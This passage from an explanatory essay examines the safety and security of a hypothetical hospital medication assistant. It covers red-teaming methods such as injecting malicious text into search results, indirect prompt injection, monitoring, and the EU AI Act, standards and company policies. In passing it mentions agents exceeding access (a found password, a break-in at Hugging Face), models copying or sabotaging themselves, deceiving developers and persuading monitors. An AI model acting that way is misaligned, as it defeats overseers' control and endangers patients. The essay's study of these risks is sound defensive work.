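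The medical agent still failed a third of its tasks, so obeying the rules did not mean doing the job well. The researchers also left out ten enforceable medical rules because they had no expert to write them. These included rules on the right dosage units for each drug, which are among the rules a methotrexate patient needs most. Engineers may find the code easy to write, but they need a pharmacist to supply the knowledge.

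Hong and colleagues also point out that a single constraint can serve both safety and security. A company's rule that refunds above $50 need approval protects it from both fraud and honest mistakes. Whether people call it a safety or a security requirement depends on which source of risk they have in mind. The rule "No draft may differ from the last approved prescription" serves both purposes too. Engineers need to write each rule only once, but they have to test it against both muddled messages and deliberate attempts to get around it.

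### Testing the model and testing the hospital

Tests for accidents need a random sample of real messages, large enough to show whether the failure rate is acceptable to the hospital. Tests for attacks need people or programs that adapt their attacks as they go. Reports on both kinds of test should identify the version tested and list the remaining failures.

The two kinds of "red teaming" that Khlaaf distinguishes leave different evidence. Probing the assistant for dangerous drafts produces a collection of bad outputs. In a staged attack, a team would target the working service without warning the staff on duty, perhaps by trying to get a false dose for an invented patient as far as the dispensary. The result is a timeline of when someone noticed, whom they called and how long they took to stop the attack.

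A hospital's model could resist an attack that its staff fail to detect, or the reverse. The model might refuse every request for opioids while nobody notices that one account has sent 500 of them. Or the model might be easy to fool, but staff stop the attack within ten minutes. The hospital should therefore ask for both a list of the model's outputs and a timeline of the staff's response.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, describe a third type of test, which they also call red teaming. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, tested NVIDIA's research assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes a report. Normally, they would have had to write a document containing malicious instructions that the assistant's search would find. If the attack then failed, they could not have told whether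 the assistant had resisted the instructions or never received them. They therefore inserted the malicious text directly into the search results and checked its effect at three later stages.

They prepared 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, because a language model's behaviour varies. That made 2,310 runs and 6,930 measurements. The supplier of the medication assistant could similarly plant attack text directly in test messages and check the draft, the filter and the pharmacist's screen in turn. This would show which control stopped each attack, but not how often patients paste in such text or whether the hospital's staff would notice.

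### Frameworks from Cisco and NVIDIA

Cisco, which sells network and AI security products, defines security and safety separately in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025). AI security protects systems from unauthorised use and from attacks on their availability and integrity, and keeps them accountable. AI safety helps systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. Ghosh and colleagues instead treat security as one part of safety, a term they use for preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial".

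Cisco's framework is mostly a catalogue of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 categories of harmful content. Chang and colleagues suggest testing whether each way of getting past a guardrail can produce each kind of harmful content. An engineer could use the catalogue to check a threat model for gaps, but it covers accidents less well. All 25 categories describe content, such as false information or unauthorised medical advice, so none clearly fits a patient who goes without tablets because the assistant has crashed.

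NVIDIA's framework is more useful to testers, and the company published 10,796 records of test runs that outsiders can examine. The framework also relies on additional AI agents to attack, defend and evaluate the system. Ghosh and colleagues left to future work the agent that would oversee the others, and Anthropic's experience with a monitor that a model could persuade is a reason for caution. They tested a fairly simple system, a research assistant that follows fixed steps and does not choose its own tools.

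Both companies have an interest in the answer. Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework with those of competitors and public bodies on seven criteria they chose, and give Cisco a "yes" on all seven and no other framework more than one. They also acknowledge that the first version does not fully match attacks to the controls that would prevent them, which is what a hospital would most want. Ghosh and colleagues place prompt injection and invented facts in their lowest category of impact. That may be reasonable for a research assistant, but either could be fatal in the medication assistant. A hospital can use the catalogue and the test method, but it has to write its own list of losses.

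### Monitoring, repair, reporting and retirement

The FDA warns that nobody can eliminate every threat to a connected medical device, so the work continues after launch. Engineers should monitor how many drafts the filter blocks and how many the pharmacist rejects. If rejections fall, the assistant may have improved, or the pharmacist may have stopped looking. The hospital can find out which by occasionally adding known errors to her queue, including plausible ones, with a safeguard that keeps them from reaching a patient. Airports test X-ray screeners in much the same way, with false images of weapons. Someone also needs the authority to act on what the monitoring shows.

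When monitoring finds a problem, the hospital needs options between carrying on and shutting everything down. Ghosh and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier state, switching to read-only mode, and asking a human before any critical or irreversible step. In read-only mode, the assistant could still look up a prescription for the pharmacist but not draft a new one.

A proper repair includes a test that the old version fails and the new one passes, and engineers then rerun the earlier tests. Adding one malicious sentence to a list of banned phrases is inadequate, since the attacker can reword it. For devices already in use, FDA guidance from 2016 recommends judging a weakness by how likely someone is to exploit it, how it would affect the device and how severely it could harm patients. On that basis, the supplier should fix a weakness that lets planted text change a dose before one that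 lets it make the assistant rude.

An update can also make the original analysis obsolete. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If the supplier replaces the model with one that can also search records, the engineers have to redraw the control structure and revise the threat model, even if the pharmacist's screen looks the same.

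An incident report should treat both accident and attack as possible causes until the evidence rules one out. It should go to any regulator the law requires and to the supplier, who should pass it on to other hospitals that use the assistant. It should also lead to changes that help future patients, rather than end with a finding of "user error".

Retiring the assistant is the easiest step to neglect. The hospital has to cancel the assistant's logins, give patients another way to request tablets, and delete the assistant's copies of messages except those it must keep for inquiries or legal claims. It also has to shut down the service behind the website link, because removing the link alone may leave the service accepting messages. An engineer can prove that the assistant no longer has access by trying its old login and recording that the hospital's system rejects it.

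## How laws, standards and company policies make the duties specific

A conscientious supplier might do all this work voluntarily, but hospitals that want more certainty rely on laws, technical standards that explain how to comply with them, and the policies AI companies write for themselves. Some of these texts state duties precisely enough for an inspector to check compliance, while others are hardly more specific than the earlier principles.

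### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places detailed duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name. High-risk systems include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment (Annex III). The medication assistant would probably be a high-risk medical device because its drafts influence treatment, though its supplier might argue that it only does paperwork.

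The first paragraph of Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. "Appropriate" is about as vague as the OECD's "unreasonable". The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text and a summary with no legal force.

Under the second paragraph, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. The paragraph doesn't name cybersecurity, although the "other relevant performance metrics" it mentions could include it. The third paragraph requires providers to declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The assistant's supplier might have to declare how many honest messages in 1,000 lead to a wrong dose. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness and cybersecurity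 too, but neither article requires providers to report attack results by number of attempts.

The fourth paragraph, on accidents, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. The hurried message in two languages is a good example. Providers may use redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. If a system keeps learning after its release, providers must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later behaviour. For example, if the assistant learned from the drafts that pharmacists approved, every wrong dose a pharmacist missed would teach it to repeat the mistake.

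The fifth paragraph requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, but text that somebody planted to change a dose is clearly an input designed to make the model err.

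Read literally, the Act sets a stricter standard for accidents than for attacks. Systems must be as resilient to errors "as possible", whereas security measures need only be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. A court might well reduce the difference, because the first paragraph requires an "appropriate" level of both robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and argues that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of performance.

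The words "unauthorised third parties" could also be hard to apply. The man who wants an opioid prescription is a registered patient, and the hospital allows him to use the assistant. The sensible reading is that he has no authority to alter its behaviour, so the fifth paragraph applies to him. An agent that finds a doctor's password and opens a locked record is harder to classify, because it isn't a third party. The fourth paragraph would have to cover its behaviour as an error or inconsistency, but those terms don't fit a deliberate search for access very well.

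### Later dates and some exceptions

Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, which would include the medication assistant. Lawmakers said the main reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

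If the supplier sells its first copy of the assistant before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

This exception could discourage security work. Suppose the supplier finds in 2029 that it can stop most planted text by redesigning how the assistant reads messages. If the redesign counts as a significant change, the supplier must bring the whole assistant into line with the Act, but Article 15 requires nothing if it leaves the weakness alone. Other duties, such as those in medical device law, may still require a fix. Regulators could help by making clear that ordinary security repairs do not count as significant changes.

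The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which matters if the assistant is part of a larger medical product. AI used only for purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The assistant should still qualify, even if its supplier describes it as a tool for faster paperwork, because an error in a draft can kill a patient.

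By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that providers can skip the overlapping duties in the AI Act. A medical device supplier might then satisfy parts of Article 15 by complying with medical device law.

A high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The provider must still address accuracy and robustness separately, so evidence about attacks and evidence about accidents may come from different procedures. The assistant's supplier probably can't rely on this, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

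### The standards behind "appropriate"

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following it meet the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in one article, but the Commission's *General FAQ* lists them as separate areas for standards, so the drafters were given three separate tasks.

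The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN and CENELEC sent it to their national members for comment. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, publication is due on 12 January 2027. The draft covers only the fifth paragraph of Article 15. It has 25 groups of measures, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the paragraph's five kinds of problem.

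It also defines indirect prompt injection, and the definition clearly covers the text on the arthritis website. Testers would have to consider what an attacker knows and apply acceptance criteria, which the law does not mention.

If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets a provider use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This is practical, but how well it works depends a good deal on how critically someone reads the justification. The draft also defines cybersecurity risk partly by the probability of an incident, so engineers will again have to estimate the probability of attacks that nobody has tried yet.

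The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, so it doesn't tell the hospital's supplier how to stop an intruder who edits the file of doses with a stolen password. It also doesn't set up its own risk management system. Engineers would add their findings about attacks to one process for the whole AI system, much as a hospital could record accidental and deliberate causes of the same loss in one table. The standard for that process is also a draft, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) invites comments from the German public until 11 November 2026.

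Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists 18 published European AI standards and related documents, and 35 in preparation. One of the main drafts is named for cybersecurity and none is named for robustness, although drafters may cover robustness under another title. An important standard, on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It covers how a provider manages quality, so a provider could follow it well and still not know how often attacks that use planted text should be allowed to succeed.

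To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on delayed standards that get a positive response from national members. They will address comments from that stage in the next version. If a pharmacist points out a dangerous gap in a draft, the first published version may still contain it. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary. A flawed standard in 2027 may be more useful than a better one in 2029, provided the next version is actually published.

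### General-purpose models

The assistant's supplier probably builds on a language model from a larger company. The AI Act has separate rules for such general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. This threshold doesn't measure how safe or secure the model is.

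Article 55 gives the developers of these models four main duties. They must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. A hospital deals with the assistant's supplier, not the model's developer, but the supplier and developer must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier needs to comply with the Act.

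*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains in its "Safety and Security" chapter how developers can meet Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signing the code has less legal value than complying with a harmonised standard, because the code gives no presumption of conformity.

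The chapter treats safety and security together at the beginning and end of the process. Each developer writes one Safety and Security Framework that explains how it manages systemic risks, and sends the Commission's AI Office one Safety and Security Model Report for each model. It must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. The developer decides how much of each risk is acceptable, but must define the levels in advance and justify them.

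The chapter separates safety mitigations from security mitigations, but it draws the line in a different place from Article 15. Safety mitigations include filters and training a model to refuse harmful requests, and they must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks. Security mitigations protect the model from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Resistance to malicious inputs is therefore part of cybersecurity in Article 15 but part of safety in the code. If a developer tells the hospital that its model has strong "security" under the code, the hospital learns that the model is hard to steal, but learns very little about how well it resists planted text.

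Developers must state which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The insider threats include a model that copies or sabotages itself, so the code covered AI systems as adversaries a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers need not protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

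Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend mostly on the result. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The deadline for a death is the same whether an accident or an attack caused it, so staff don't have to determine the cause before they report it.

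### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement started with new models and extends to existing ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet, so companies don't yet know how strictly it will interpret words such as "adequate".

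The 2026 amendment also gives the AI Office powers over many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, and seal rooms during an inspection. They can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until it cooperates. If the assistant's supplier built it on another company's model, national authorities would usually supervise the assistant instead.

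### A security standard and a missing safety partner

ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, approved *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American security agencies. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for standards under the AI Act, so following ETSI's standard does not give a supplier a presumption of conformity with the Act.

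The standard has 13 principles covering five phases of a system's life. The four design principles are about training staff, designing for security, managing threats, and making humans responsible. The five development principles are about protecting assets, infrastructure and the supply chain, as well as keeping records and testing. One principle covers deployment, two cover maintenance (updates and monitoring), and one covers the disposal of data and models. Most principles name who is responsible, such as "Developers", which would include the assistant's supplier, or "System Operators", which would include the hospital.

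Provisions vary in how much detail they give. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to design systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This covers the planted text, the hurried message and a crashed dose filter. But ETSI gives no pass mark, so an inspector checking whether the assistant complied would have to choose the tests and decide how many failures to accept.

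Provision 5.2.4-1.2 is much easier to check. It requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others. A hash works much like Alice's checksum, except that an attacker can't feasibly make a different file with the same hash. The hospital's staff can compute the hash of the file they received and compare it with the supplier's hash, which must come from a source the attacker can't alter. Either a failed download or an intruder can cause a mismatch, so the check serves both safety and security.

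ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Operators shall test a system before deployment and keep logs. They should use independent testers for security and analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour, whether it comes from poisoned data or ordinary drift. A hospital that keeps logs but never analyses them could therefore still meet the mandatory parts of the monitoring principle.

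Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. Engineers have long had standards for it in industrial equipment, cars and medical software, but AI is harder to fit into them. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can assess them with existing standards, need additional methods, or cannot assess them at all. It also sorts uses by how directly the AI can affect safety. A language model that writes the dose on a prescription, for example, would raise many more safety questions than one that sorts a pharmacy's messages.

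A technical report offers information but sets no requirements. The existing report couldn't refer to ETSI's standard, which came out almost two years later. ETSI's 25 references include several security frameworks and an early version of OpenAI's safety policy, but no functional-safety standard. So a supplier could follow ETSI's standard closely without learning how safety engineers would show that the rate of wrong doses is acceptably low. ISO and IEC are also preparing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, which Portail Qualité still listed as under development in July 2026. Its drafters could still refer to ETSI's standard.

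### California's law on frontier models

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

A developer of that size must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, so a company could comply with the law by publishing and following a weak framework.

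A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. One patient poisoned by daily methotrexate would fall far below this threshold, whether the cause was a misread message or planted text.

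Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control, if either leads to death or injury. A break-in by an AI agent that injured nobody would usually count only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, but lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion covers agents that escape from a test of something else.

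The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. A developer may still weaken its framework, as Google weakened its principles, but it must publish and explain any significant change within 30 days. Until it publishes the change, breaking its existing published rules can be illegal.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of themselves

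The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers dangerous capabilities in three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a much higher threshold than California's. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it promises them during development too.

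The framework gives separate examples of safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not want), and security controls. Most laws do not come as close to naming the model itself as a possible adversary. A filter that blocks requests for malicious code belongs in the first group, monitoring an agent's actions in the second, and protecting model weights in the third. Weight protection would have to stop a model trying to copy itself as well as a thief.

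Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also distinguishes safeguards on a model's use from protection of its weights. Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The safeguards on use were meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security measures were meant to protect the weights, mainly from capable attackers without the resources of a state.

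One of these measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, which gives security staff many chances to notice. The limit works equally well against an employee, an outside intruder or the model itself. It does not prevent jailbreaks, because a dangerous answer takes up only a few kilobytes.

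Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies on published safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which cover misuse and dangers from the model's own behaviour. It also weakens an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic might now continue if it had no significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies argue in effect that one careful developer can't make the world safe by falling behind. The argument has some force, but safeguards that depend on competitors' behaviour become weaker as competition intensifies.

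The policies are more detailed than the AI principles, and the companies have security staff and test results to support them. But each company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Neither policy covers an ordinary dosing error, so the hospital has to rely on medical device law, Article 15 and its contract with the supplier for that.

The table's thresholds determine when a duty applies. None of them is a maximum rate of wrong outputs or successful attacks.

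| Instrument | Duty on accidents | Duty on attacks | Evidence required | Numerical threshold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (from 2027 or 2028) | Be as resilient as possible to errors and faults | Resist unauthorised third parties | Technical documentation; declared accuracy | None | The provider or an outside assessor, then public authorities |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the EU code | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control | Make safeguards withstand jailbreaks; protect the model from theft | Framework, model reports, incident reports | 10^25 training operations | The Commission's AI Office |
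| prEN 18282 (draft) | Left to other standards | Measures and tests for AI-specific attacks | Records of threats, measures and tests | None in Article 15, which it supports | Outside assessors, where the law requires them |
| ETSI's standard | Withstand unexpected inputs and failure | Withstand attacks; secure data, models and suppliers | Audit trail, security tests, hashes, logs | None | Customers or auditors, if they choose to |
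| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on functional safety | Not its main subject | None, since it is only guidance | None | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | Manage catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Protect unreleased weights; describe safeguards | Published framework, incident reports | 10^26 training operations; $500 million revenue; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion damage | Attorney General |
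| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Safeguards against a misaligned model | Safeguards against malicious users; security controls | Capability and safeguards reports | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI's own advisory group, leadership and board |
| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Assess the danger from the model's own behaviour | Safeguards against misuse; protection of weights | Safety goals and Risk Reports | No single figure | Mainly Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
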